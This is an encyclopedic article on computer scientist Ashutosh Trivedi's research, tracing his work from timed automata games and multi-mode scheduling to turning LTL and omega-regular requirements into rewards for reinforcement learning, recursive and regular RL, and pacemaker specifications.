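# Ashutosh Trivedi: from formal verification to safe reinforcement learning

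## Education, academic posts and early work on timed games

Ashutosh Trivedi is a computer scientist who has been an associate professor at the University of Colorado Boulder since 2023. He trained in formal verification, in which researchers prove by mathematical or algorithmic means that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Much of his work since 2018 concerns systems that learn. The university, in its profile *Ashutosh Trivedi*, says his research combines formal methods (the family of techniques that includes verification), reinforcement learning, game theory and software analysis. Its applications include medical devices and software whose decisions have legal consequences.

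Trivedi explains the turn to learning on his home page. His examples are a self-driving car that decides to stop, a pacemaker that decides to pace, and COMPAS, a program that rates how likely a person is to reoffend. All of them adapt their behaviour to data, whereas formal methods developed around systems whose behaviour engineers fix in advance. He argues that data-driven systems therefore "demand a paradigm shift" in those methods. A second reason, inferred from his papers, may be that the games he studied as a doctoral student and the decision problems of reinforcement learning rest on the same kind of equation.

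### Career

Trivedi wrote his master's dissertation, *Techniques in Symbolic Model Checking*, at IIT Bombay in 2003, according to his *List of Publications* at the University of Colorado Boulder. Model checking verifies a system by using an algorithm to explore every state the system can reach. Symbolic model checking uses formulas to handle large sets of states at once. He wrote his doctoral dissertation, *Competitive Optimisation on Timed Automata*, at the University of Warwick in 2009. His supervisor was Marcin Jurdziński, whose own page, *Marcin Jurdzinski*, lists Trivedi as a PhD student from 2005 to 2009.

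Trivedi then held postdoctoral posts at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. His CV does not date them, but his joint publications suggest a rough order. In *Ashutosh Trivedi*, the University of Oxford lists research reports he wrote with Marta Kwiatkowska's group there from 2009 on, and his papers with Rajeev Alur of Pennsylvania begin in 2011. He returned to IIT Bombay as an assistant professor in 2012.

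Trivedi's CV lists no position between the end of his Bombay post in 2015 and the start of his assistant professorship at Boulder in 2017, and the public record does not show what post he held in between. He was already working with Boulder researchers during those two years. His group's page, *Trustworthy Reasoning and Intelligence*, lists two master's students from this period, one he co-advised with Evan Chang in 2015–2016 and another he co-advised with Sriram Sankaranarayanan in 2016–2017. CUPLV, the university's programming languages and verification group, named him among its authors in December 2016 and among its professors in May 2017, but a 2016 journal article still gives IIT Bombay as his affiliation.

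Boulder promoted him to associate professor in 2023. He was on sabbatical in 2024–25, according to an earlier version of his university profile. In 2024 the Royal Society awarded him a Wolfson Visiting Fellowship, at the University of Liverpool according to his biography.

### Automata, games and learning

A railway may want a guarantee that the gate at a level crossing is never open while a train passes. Testing covers only some of the possible sequences of events, while verification covers all of them but needs a mathematical model of the crossing and a specification, which is the requirement written in a language with exact meaning. Either can be an automaton, a machine with a set of states that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. For the crossing, an automaton could track whether the gate is open and reject any sequence in which a train enters before the gate has closed.

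The order of events is often not enough, because the gate at the crossing must also close fast enough. A timed automaton adds clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate. A move can reset a clock to zero, and a condition on the clocks can restrict when a move is available. For example, a train resets a clock when it passes a sensor, and the gate must close before that clock reaches 5.

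Computing a correct design is harder than verifying a finished one, and researchers treat it as a game between two players. The controller makes the choices that the engineer can program, and the environment makes all the others, such as when the next train comes. A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move after any history of play. A controller strategy that wins against every environment strategy amounts to a program that works whatever happens.

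An environment that always does its worst is a pessimistic assumption, and for many systems chance is a better one. In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses actions and chance decides the next state. Let T(s) be the shortest expected time in which the agent can get from state s to a target. At the target, T is 0. Everywhere else it satisfies

T(s) = min over actions a of [ time that a takes + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · T(s′) ],

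where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. In words, the best total from here is the cost of the best next step plus the average of the best totals from wherever that step may lead. This is an optimality equation, and someone who knows all the probabilities can solve it directly. Reinforcement learning (RL) is for an agent that does not know them and has to learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Model-free RL does so without first estimating the probabilities: the agent acts, observes what follows and corrects its estimates of the values.

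### A race to the target

Trivedi's doctoral work added an opponent and real-valued clocks to equations of this form. In *Reachability-time games on timed automata*, first presented at the ICALP conference in 2007, Jurdziński and Trivedi (2009) studied a game between a player Min, who wants to reach a target soon, and a player Max, who wants to delay this. The player who owns the automaton's current location decides how long to wait and which move to make.

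A small example shows why moving as early as possible can be a mistake. The game has one clock, which starts at 0. Min can leave the first location when the clock shows 1, by a move that resets it, or when it shows 2, by a move that does not. Max must then move to the target before the clock passes 3, and waits as long as possible. If Min leaves at 1, the clock returns to 0 and Max can wait three more units, for a total of 4. If Min leaves at 2, Max can wait only one more unit, for a total of 3, so leaving later is better for Min.

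In most timed games the players can choose from infinitely many delays, since a clock reading is a real number. To make the problem finite, Jurdziński and Trivedi divide the clock readings into regions. Two readings are in the same region if every condition that compares clocks, or differences between clocks, with whole numbers is true of both or false of both. One clock with a limit of 3 has seven regions: the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the three open intervals between them. With several clocks, a region also fixes the order of their fractional parts.

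It remains to find the best delay within a region. On each region, the time left under best play turns out to be either a whole number or a whole number minus the reading of one clock. In the example, the time left once Max is to move is 3 minus the clock. Imagine now that Min could make either move at any time t in some interval. The resetting move would give a total of t + 3, which grows with t. The other move would give t + (3 − t), which is 3 whatever t is. In neither case does a longer wait bring the total down, and Jurdziński and Trivedi prove that this holds in general. Once a player has settled on a move and a region in which to make it, Min does best at the region's start and Max at its end. Some clock shows a whole number at each of those boundaries, so the players need only instructions of the form "wait until clock c shows b, then make move a", and there are finitely many of these.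 (An open interval has no first moment, so Min can sometimes only come as close to the best time as desired.)

The regions and these instructions form a finite graph, which Jurdziński and Trivedi solve by strategy improvement. The algorithm fixes a strategy, computes the resulting times, switches to a better move wherever one exists, and repeats the process with the new strategy. Each change strictly improves the strategy, and there are finitely many strategies, so the algorithm eventually stops at a solution of the optimality equations.

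Eugene Asarin and Oded Maler had earlier shown that an algorithm can solve such games, but only on automata that rule out infinitely many moves in a finite time. They also gave no upper bound on the running time. The new method works on all timed automata. It also yields a proof that each game has a single value, which both players can approach with strategies that depend only on the current location and clock values. Jurdziński and Trivedi also proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for automata with at least two clocks. An algorithm can solve it in time exponential in the size of the automaton, but every algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, which can make it impractical to compute controllers for large systems.

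The pair went on to games about average time and to timed automata with prices, both in 2008.

### Chance enters the game

Components fail at random, and communication protocols make random choices by design. Neither the controller nor a hostile environment chooses these events. Trivedi studied them with Kwiatkowska and Vojtěch Forejt of Oxford and Gethin Norman of Glasgow. In *Expected Reachability-Time Games* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016), one player, Min, tries to minimise the expected time to reach a target, while the other, Max, tries to maximise it. Both propose a delay and an action at the same time. The proposal with the shorter delay takes effect, or Max's if the delays are equal. Chance then determines the next location and which clocks reset to zero.

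These games can lack a single value. The upper value is the lowest expected time that Min can guarantee, and the lower value is the highest that Max can guarantee. In the turn-based games of 2007 the two always agree. Forejt and colleagues give an example in which they do not, with one clock that starts at 0 and a first location that both players can leave:

| Whose move takes effect | At exactly 0 | At a later time x, up to 1 |
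|---|---|---|
| Min's | total time 1 | total time x |
| Max's | total time 0 | total time 1 |

If Min has to commit first, the total is 1 whatever time Min proposes. If Min proposes 0, Max waits and Min's move takes effect. If Min proposes a later time, Max moves at or before that time, but after 0. If Max has to commit first and proposes 0, Max's move wins any tie and the game ends at once. If Max proposes a later time, Min moves just after 0, making the total as close to 0 as Min likes. The upper value is therefore 1 and the lower value 0. Whoever commits first loses, as in rock-paper-scissors, and players in this model cannot randomise to avoid this.

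Forejt and colleagues therefore asked whether the upper value is at most some given number, which still has a definite answer. To answer it, they had to repair the argument about regions, which fails when chance is involved. Suppose a clock reads x, between 0 and 1, and there are two routes to the target. On the first, a fair coin decides between arrival at once and arrival after one more unit, so the expected time is 0.5. On the second, the player waits until the clock shows 1, which takes 1 − x. The better route changes at x = 0.5, in the middle of a region, and the value is no longer a whole number or a whole number minus a clock reading.

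They solved this with a larger class of functions, built from the two old forms by taking minimums, maximums and weighted averages. The value of such a function never changes by more than the clock readings do. This is enough to prove that players still lose nothing if they name a region and move only at its start or end. From any starting point, the simplified game has a finite number of states, at most exponential in the size of the automaton.

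For finite games of this type, the question is in both NP and co-NP, which means that a "yes" and a "no" each have a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. The simplified game can be exponentially larger than the original, so the certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. This puts the original question in NEXPTIME and co-NEXPTIME. The result is only an upper bound, unlike the exact result for the games without chance. The first version of the work, from a 2010 conference, covered only systems certain to end, and Forejt and colleagues reported in 2016 that its proofs contained "a significant flaw". The journal article corrects the proofs and drops the restriction.

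### Scheduling with Alur and Wojtczak

With Alur and Dominik Wojtczak, Trivedi instead studied a model simple enough for fast algorithms. Their paper *Optimal Scheduling for Constant-Rate Multi-Mode Systems* won the best paper award at HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems and control, in 2012. *Verifying linear temporal specifications of constant-rate multi-mode systems* (2023), by other researchers, defines such a system as a finite set of modes, each of which lists the constant speed at which every variable changes. A schedule is a sequence of modes with a duration for each. It changes each variable by the sum, over the sequence, of each mode's duration multiplied by the variable's speed in that mode.

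In a simple example, two rooms share one heater with three modes. In the first, room A gains 2 degrees an hour while room B loses 1. In the second, B gains 2 and A loses 1. In the third, the heater is off and both rooms lose 1 degree an hour. An hour in each mode returns both rooms to their starting temperatures, since A changes by 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and B by −1 + 2 − 1 = 0. If the scheduler spends ten minutes in each mode instead, it can repeat the cycle forever and keep both temperatures within a third of a degree of where they started.

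The same reasoning applies to any number of variables. If some mixture of the modes has zero effect, a scheduler that starts strictly inside the safe range can shorten the cycle until it fits within that range. If no mixture does, some weighted sum of the variables grows at every moment in every mode, so the system must eventually leave any bounded range. Without the "off" mode, for example, the sum of the two temperatures rises by 1 degree an hour whatever the scheduler does. Finding such a mixture means solving a set of linear equations and inequalities, for which fast methods exist. The scheduler may switch modes at any time, whereas in timed games conditions on the clocks restrict each move, and solving the game takes exponential time.

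Real rates are seldom so exact. *Safe Schedulability of Bounded-Rate Multi-Mode Systems* (2013), by Trivedi, Alur, Forejt and Salar Moarref, lets each rate vary within limits, and the scheduler again faces an environment that picks the worst rates. The paper cites earlier work on "green scheduling", which aims to cut peak power demand; a simple case is a heater that serves one room at a time.

### Bombay and the way to Boulder

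At IIT Bombay, Trivedi's most frequent co-author was Shankara Narayanan Krishna. Much of their joint work determines which timed problems an algorithm can solve. One line of this work concerns timed games in which each location has a price per unit of time. *Weighted Timed Games* (Monmege, Brihaye and colleagues, 2014), a talk on joint work with Krishna, Lakshmi Manasa and Trivedi, used a Danish case of eight houses with solar panels. Such a house can sell power as well as buy it, so the price can be negative, and the talk presented positive results for games with such prices. A second line concerns timed automata that can call one another like procedures in a program, a model that Trivedi and Wojtczak had published in 2010. Krishna, Manasa and Trivedi proved in 2015 that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a system reaches a given state within a time limit.

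Trivedi continued to work on multi-mode systems in Boulder, where Fabio Somenzi joined him. In 2018 they published a version of the model with random behaviour. That year, they and other colleagues also began to translate logical requirements into rewards for a learning agent.

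## Turning logical requirements into rewards

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for training an agent on a logical requirement instead of a hand-written reward, and describes it as the first solution of its kind for model-free RL. Trivedi wrote the paper with Mateo Perez and Fabio Somenzi, also at Boulder, and with Ernst Moritz Hahn, Sven Schewe and Dominik Wojtczak (Trivedi's co-author on scheduling) at the University of Liverpool. They released it in October 2018, and it appeared at TACAS in 2019. The six went on to write several more papers together.

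An RL algorithm needs a numerical reward after every step. It maximises either the long-run average of these rewards or a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. But a requirement such as "keep delivering parcels and never enter the stairwell" is true or false of a whole infinite run. Requirements of this kind that a finite automaton can check are called omega-regular objectives. Engineers often write these objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can express some but not all of them. Its main operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). G ¬stairwell means that the robot never enters the stairwell, G F deliver means that it delivers again and again forever, and F G home means that it eventually stays at home forever.

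The obvious reward, one point per delivery, can favor the wrong strategy because the requirement does not depend on how often the robot delivers. Suppose one strategy is certain to deliver once every ten steps, while a riskier one will either deliver at every step or never deliver, with equal probability. The riskier strategy earns an average of 0.5 points per step and the reliable one 0.1, but only the reliable one is sure to meet the requirement.

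### Rewards from a Rabin automaton

Researchers reward an agent for its history by running an automaton for the requirement alongside the MDP. Each state of this "product" combines a state of the environment with a state of the automaton, so the agent can track its progress towards the requirement. In 2014 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of transition sets, each with a good set and a bad set. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. Their method picks a pair, rewards its good transitions and penalises its bad ones. They claimed that if some strategy is certain to meet the requirement, then for some pair a heavy enough penalty leads the agent to such a strategy.

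Hahn and colleagues refute this with a two-by-two grid. The agent starts in one corner, must never enter the opposite corner, and must eventually stay forever in one of the two remaining cells. It can either rest or go. Going moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The agent always succeeds if it goes once and then rests.

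Each Rabin pair, however, rewards only one of the two permitted cells. Take the pair that rewards the cell in the starting row. If the agent lands in the other permitted cell, resting there earns it nothing, so it goes again. It then enters the forbidden corner with probability p and returns to the start with probability 1 − p. Its chance v of ending up in the rewarded cell satisfies

v = p + (1 − p)² · v, which gives v = 1/(2 − p).

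The same reasoning gives 1/(1 + p) for the other pair. At p = 1/2, both chances are 2/3, so the agent fails a third of the time whichever pair the designer picks, even though it could always complete the task.

A single pair with no bad transitions can mislead the agent too. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office and earns a reward for each round. An electrical wire hangs across one of the connecting paths. The robot can avoid it by doubling back through the other rooms, or it can try to fix the wire, at a one-in-five risk of breaking down permanently. If each leg of the patrol takes one step, a safe round takes six steps and a round past the fixed wire takes four. With one point per round, the robot averages 1/6, or about 0.17, points per step if it avoids the wire and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2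 if it tries to fix it, so the reward favours the riskier choice.

The six eventually proved that this approach cannot work in general. *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) shows that Rabin automata cannot be correctly turned into rewards without giving them extra memory. This is because an agent can always minimize its reward by considering only the current state, but may need to remember more to violate a Rabin condition.

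### A Büchi automaton and a rewarded sink

The 2018 method instead uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run takes transitions marked as accepting infinitely often, so there are no pairs to choose between. But a deterministic Büchi automaton, in which the current state and the next event determine the next state, cannot express some omega-regular objectives, such as F G home. Nondeterministic Büchi automata, which allow a choice of next state, can express every omega-regular objective, but the right choice may depend on events that have not happened yet.

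Hahn and colleagues therefore use limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which restrict choice tightly. Such an automaton has an initial part without accepting transitions and a deterministic final part, connected by a single guess. For F G home, crossing to the final part is a guess that the robot will stay at home from now on. Every further step at home is then an accepting transition, and leaving home means failure. In the product, making the guess is an extra action for the agent. The agent can wait until it reaches a part of the environment where it can stay at home, so it does not need to know the future. Earlier work by Hahn, Schewe and others had shown how to build these automata without changing the best achievable probability of success.

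The agent earns a reward only by reaching an extra state, a sink that it cannot leave. Whenever it takes an accepting transition, it moves to the sink with probability 1 − ζ (zeta) and carries on as before with probability ζ. Its task is therefore to maximise its chance of reaching the sink, which standard algorithms such as Q-learning can do.

A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1, because the chance of missing it n times in a row is ζⁿ, which shrinks to zero. A run with k accepting transitions should earn nothing, but it still reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ. At ζ = 0.9, a strategy that always makes ten accepting transitions and then fails scores 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.651. It wrongly beats a strategy that succeeds half the time and makes no accepting transitions otherwise, which scores 0.5. At ζ = 0.99, the failing strategy scores 0.096, so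 the ranking is correct.

Hahn and colleagues prove that for every MDP and objective there is a threshold below 1 such that, for any ζ above it, a strategy that maximises the chance of reaching the sink also maximises the chance of meeting the requirement. The proof puts a limit on the undeserved credit. Fix a strategy that depends only on the current product state. Let a be its true probability of success, s(ζ) its probability of reaching the sink, and f the expected number of accepting transitions before the run settles into the set of states where it will remain. Since 1 − ζᵏ is never more than k(1 − ζ),

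a ≤ s(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ) · f.

There are finitely many such strategies, so some definite gap d separates the success probability of the best from that of the next best. Once (1 − ζ) times the largest f is smaller than d, no inferior strategy can make up the difference. In the example f is 10 and d is 0.5, so any ζ above 0.95 is safe. (The ranking actually changes at about 0.933.)

If some strategy is certain to succeed, every ζ between 0 and 1 works, because only strategies that are certain to succeed reach the sink with probability 1. Otherwise, the threshold depends on f and d, which depend on transition probabilities that the agent does not know. The designer therefore has to choose ζ without knowing whether it is high enough.

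### Small models and Mungojerrie

Hahn and colleagues tested the method on 21 models with 3 to 122 states, including the four-cell grid and a traffic network from Sadigh's paper. A model checker, which unlike the learner had full access to each MDP, confirmed the success probabilities the learner had found. In 19 of the models, some strategy was certain to succeed.

In one model, "deferred", a ζ that works in theory can fail in practice. The agent makes one choice between two chains of states. One chain has accepting transitions throughout but ends in failure. The other has none until it reaches a region where success is permanent. Since success is certain on the good chain, any ζ should work. But when ζ was close to 0, the bad chain also led to the sink almost every time, and after 20,000 episodes of 80 steps the learner rated the two chains equally. It mixed them and so succeeded half the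 time. At higher values of ζ it switched abruptly to the good chain, although its estimate for the bad chain reached the true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999. A ζ this high makes rewards rare, since on average only one accepting transition in 10,000 leads to the sink.

The group ran these experiments in its own tool, Mungojerrie. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Mungojerrie*, liken writing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, and their own translation to a compiler. The user supplies a finite model and a requirement written as an automaton or an LTL formula. Mungojerrie turns the requirement into rewards, by the ζ method or one of several others, and trains an agent. Its model checker then computes how often the learned strategy meets the requirement. The tool also handles games in which a second player works against the agent.

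In one example, a gambler starts with 5 units, makes fair bets and wants to reach 7, but quits if her wealth falls to 1 more than once. Mungojerrie learns a strategy that succeeds with probability 5/7. No strategy can do better, because fair bets keep her expected wealth at 5, and a higher chance of reaching 7 would raise it above 5.

Hahn and colleagues also used the tool to show that an agent can learn much better from one automaton than from another that accepts exactly the same runs. They compared two automata for the requirement "eventually x forever, or y again and again", in an environment they built so that long stretches of x can give way permanently to y, or the reverse. With one automaton, 2,000 episodes were enough to find an optimal strategy reliably. With the other, the agent tended to commit to x too soon and mostly learned strategies that succeed half the time.

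### How much experience is enough?

The 2018 theorem concerns which strategy is best and does not limit how long an agent needs to find it. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no such limit exists for most requirements. Their standard is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after a bounded number of samples the algorithm must return a strategy that is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They show that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "The light is on for the next two steps" meets this condition, but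 F goal and G ¬trap do not.

The core of their argument is a pair of environments in which the agent starts in a state with two actions. Each action leaves it there with probability 1 − p. With probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the only difference between the environments is which action leads to the goal. Until the agent has seen a transition out of the starting state, it can only guess which action is right. It needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples to meet the PAC standard. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 samples if p is 0.01 and about 1,600 if p is 0.001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran existing algorithms, including the ζ method, and found that these needed more samples as p fell.

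This does not contradict the 2018 theorem, but it means that stopping training after any given number of steps gives no guarantee about the result. That is a serious weakness in a method meant for safety-critical systems.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, accept the impossibility result but argue that an environment's complexity depends on more than its numbers of states and actions. Earlier PAC algorithms for average rewards also used a measure of how fast the average settles. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi use the ε-recurrence time, T. Under a fixed strategy, a run in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it revisits forever. T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. For the whole MDP, T is the largest such value over all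 strategies that depend only on the current state. In the two environments above, T grows as p shrinks.

Unlike the 2018 method, their algorithm, ω-PAC, estimates the transition probabilities. Until it has sampled an action k times in a given state, it treats that action as certain to succeed, so the strategy that looks best leads the agent towards whatever it has not yet explored. The agent follows that strategy for T steps, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops once everything it can reach within T steps is familiar. Perez and colleagues prove that for a suitable k the final strategy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the number of steps spent on strategies more than 9ε from the best is at most polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

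A polynomial bound can still be very large. In one test, the agent had to visit two cells of a small grid repeatedly while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states, and T was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k gives about 71 million samples of each action in each state, and the algorithm took about 40 minutes. Perez and colleagues saw no run end with a suboptimal strategy, and suggest that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

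The user also has to supply T, which is rarely known. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T for users who know the smallest transition probability, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of states. For the grid, where that probability is 0.2, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that PAC methods for LTL all need quantities of this kind, which are typically unknown. Their algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability, learns as if the guess were right, then halves the guess and starts the next stage. With probability 1, from some stage on, every strategy it produces is optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown environment, so the user cannot tell when the algorithm has reached it.

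### Learning without resets

The ζ method trains in episodes, and the agent returns to the start after each one. Industrial processes and monitoring systems run without such breaks, so Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi worked with Milad Kazemi, Sadegh Soudjani and Alvaro Velasquez on an agent that learns in one unbroken run. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez et al., 2026) translates requirements into average rewards and extends results they first reported in 2022.

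The translation covers absolute liveness specifications, such as G F deliver and F G home. If a run satisfies one of these, it still does after any finite stretch of behaviour is added to its start. The translation does not cover pure safety requirements such as G ¬stairwell, which a single visit to the stairwell violates permanently. The environment must also be "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. The best probability of success is then either 0 or 1, which is why Kazemi and colleagues can give a point for every accepting transition. A similar reward misled the office robot, but that robot could break down permanently, which cannot happen in a communicating environment.

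The automaton can still get stuck even when the environment cannot. For (F G home) ∨ (F G ¬home), the agent must commit to one alternative, and it cannot undo a wrong choice within the automaton. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state and leaves the environment unchanged. Each reset incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, a strategy that resets forever has a negative average reward, so the best strategy resets only finitely often. Those resets are harmless because no finite history can violate the requirement. As with ζ, the required penalty depends on the unknown environment.

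*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), by other researchers, translates all omega-regular objectives into average rewards. Palasamudram and colleagues note that the translation is still theoretical and has no implementation.

Kazemi and colleagues also let the designer add an ordinary reward, which is used only to compare strategies that meet the requirement. Suppose the agent must visit one state again and again but earns 1 per step only by staying in another. If it stays for k steps between visits, its average reward per step is k/(k + 2), which approaches 1 as k grows. To average exactly 1, its stays would have to keep getting longer, which requires unlimited memory.

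Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with the ζ method and with another that varies the discount factor from state to state. They first trained each method on each model without resetting the environment, using 200 random combinations of settings for 10 million steps each. On many models the older methods never found a successful strategy, while on every model some settings of the new method led to success with probability 1. This advantage largely disappeared when the older methods could train in episodes and the researchers tuned all the settings by hand. The new method, still without resets, was then faster than the ζ method on four of ten models and slower on five. It learned one 16-state model in 1 second, compared with 20 for the ζ method, but took 16 seconds on a 1,296-state grid that the ζ method learned in 3.5.

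## Learning in unbounded systems, pacemakers and controllers

The reward translation applies to environments with finitely many states, and in its simplest form the learner keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every state. No such table can cover a program that can call itself any number of times, or a network protocol that has to work for any number of computers. Trivedi and his co-authors extended RL to both kinds of system in papers from 2022 and 2024.

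### Programs that call themselves

In *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022), several MDPs can call one another, or themselves, like procedures in a program. At each call, the system saves the return point on a call stack, and it removes that point when the call ends. The system's state includes the whole stack, which can grow without limit.

The main example is a cloud computing job. Running it whole costs 8 units. It costs 0.5 to split it into three tasks and another 0.5 to combine the results. A fast server charges 1 unit per task but crashes with probability 0.4, and the task must then start again. A reliable server charges 1.5. With probability 0.3 a more urgent job interrupts it, for which the user receives 0.2 units but has to pay for an interrupt handler. The handler costs 0.01 to run, and with probability 0.3 a new interrupt arrives, so that two more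 handler calls follow. Each of those can be interrupted too, which is how the stack grows. The expected cost h of a handler call satisfies

h = 0.01 + 0.3 · 2h, which gives h = 0.025.

A task on the reliable server then costs 1.5 − 0.3 · (0.2 − 0.025) = 1.4475 on average, compared with about 1.67 for retrying on the fast server until it succeeds. The best total for the job is 1 + 3 · 1.4475 = 5.3425.

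If every procedure has only one exit, like a function that returns no value, the best action never depends on the stack. For this case, Hahn and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Recursive Q-learning, converges to the best strategy. The proof assumes that every strategy finishes in finite expected time and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

Procedures that can return different values are much harder. The right decision inside a call may depend on the stack, because the stack determines what each return value will be worth later. No algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy in such a system earns more than a given amount. Recursive Q-learning replaces the stack with a short list of numbers, the reward the agent expects after each possible return value. Stacks with the same list lead to the same decisions, so the agent needs only the list, but it has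 to learn these numbers while already relying on them. For these procedures, the convergence proof covers only systems without randomness. In ten test runs on the cloud job, the algorithm quickly found the best strategy, while ordinary Q-learning, which treated calls and returns as normal moves, stayed near a worse one.

### States as regular languages

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton accepts, and even a small automaton can accept infinitely many. Verification researchers had long used such languages to describe systems of unlimited size, a technique called regular model checking. *Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2024) brought the technique to RL. Taylor Dohmen was then Trivedi's doctoral student. In their model, each state of the environment is a regular language. Each action applies a transducer, an automaton that writes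 a new string as it reads an old one, and chance may decide which transducer is applied.

Their first case study is a row of computers that pass a token to the right. There must never be more than one token. A string such as tnnn describes a row of four in which only the leftmost has the token. The initial state is the language tn\*, a t followed by any number of n's, which covers rows of every length. With the computers numbered from 0, action a passes the token correctly from an even-numbered computer but leaves a copy behind when passing from an odd-numbered one. Action b does the reverse, and action c picks one of the two effects at random.

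Suppose the agent starts with action a. The transducer reads the t in position 0, writes n, then writes t for the next symbol and copies the rest. This turns tnnn into ntnn and the whole language tn\* into ntn\*. If the agent had chosen b, the result would have been ttn\*, which has two tokens. From ntn\*, the right actions alternate between b and a, starting with b. The token moves one place at each step, so the agent keeps reaching languages it has never seen, and a table of values would never be complete.

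Dohmen and colleagues therefore estimate values with a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input. An automaton is such a graph, with states as nodes and transitions as labelled edges. Each node starts with two bits, which record whether it is the initial state and whether it is accepting. In each of three layers, the nodes exchange information along the transitions, separately for each letter. The network then combines all the nodes into one summary, which it uses to estimate the state's value and choose an action.

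In training, the agent earned 1 for each correct step, up to 30 steps, and −1 for a mistake. The researchers compared two inputs. One was the automaton for the current language. The other was one of two small automata, which show whether the number of n's before the token is even or odd, the only thing that matters for the choice. Over five runs, the agent learned faster with the small automata, a simplification found by hand. Dohmen and colleagues explain that the original input in effect gives the network the total count, and this kind of network has difficulty working out whether a total is even.

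The agent needed no such help in other case studies. In one, every pebble on a four-by-four grid splits in two at each move, so there are 16 after four moves, but the automaton that records their paths gains only one state per move. The agent found the best strategy in about 10,000 training steps. In another, it took about 100,000 steps to learn an effective way to rewrite arithmetic expressions so that each operator follows its numbers, for example 7−1\*3 as 713\*−.

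#### What no algorithm can compute

The model is so general that no algorithm can solve it exactly in every case. Dohmen and colleagues show this with a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. It has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and rewrites one symbol at a time. They write the tape as a string and insert the machine's internal state at the position of the head. Each step of the machine changes only the part of the string next to the head, so a transducer can carry it out, and repeating a single action runs the whole program. If the agent earns a reward only when the program halts, then computing the exact value of this environment would determine whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can do for every program.

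An algorithm can approximate the values if later rewards count for less and the rewards and probabilities are computable. With rewards of at most b and a discount factor λ, everything after the first n steps is worth at most λⁿ · b/(1 − λ). For λ = 0.99 and b = 1, this falls below 0.01 after 917 steps, so the algorithm can ignore the rest. The same argument gives a PAC guarantee, which Yang, Littman and Carbin had proved impossible for most LTL requirements, where a step can matter however late it comes. But the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so in practice Dohmen and colleagues rely on the neural network, which has no guarantee.

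The work became a chapter of Dohmen's (2024) dissertation, *Regular Transformations In Sequential Optimization & Reinforcement Learning*, on uses of transducers and related machines in optimisation. Another idea in the dissertation is to discount the past instead of the future. For example, a car dealer's stock loses value every year, so a car bought k years ago counts for γᵏ of its price, for some γ below 1. Dohmen shows that in some environments, even deterministic ones, the best strategy for such an objective needs unlimited memory.

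### Pacing requirements as rewards

In his pacemaker research, Trivedi returned to timed automata and to his collaboration with Krishna in Bombay. In *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Dole, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), they worked with Kalyani Dole and Ashutosh Gupta, also in Bombay, and John Komp, Trivedi's doctoral student in Boulder. They trained an agent to act as a simple pacemaker.

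The requirements are formulas of duration calculus, a logic that can measure how long something lasts and count how often it happens. For example,

□[ℓ = 60 → 60 ≤ Σhb ≤ 100]

means that every interval of 60 seconds contains between 60 and 100 heartbeats. LTL can express the order of events but not a limit in seconds.

The pacemaker in the experiment senses and paces only the ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The specification requires a pulse when a fixed pacing interval has passed since the last pulse or natural beat, and forbids pulses more often than that interval allows. A signal that comes too soon after the previous one, within the "refractory period", does not count as a beat and restarts that period. After starting up, the pacemaker must also monitor the heart for one pacing interval before its first pulse.

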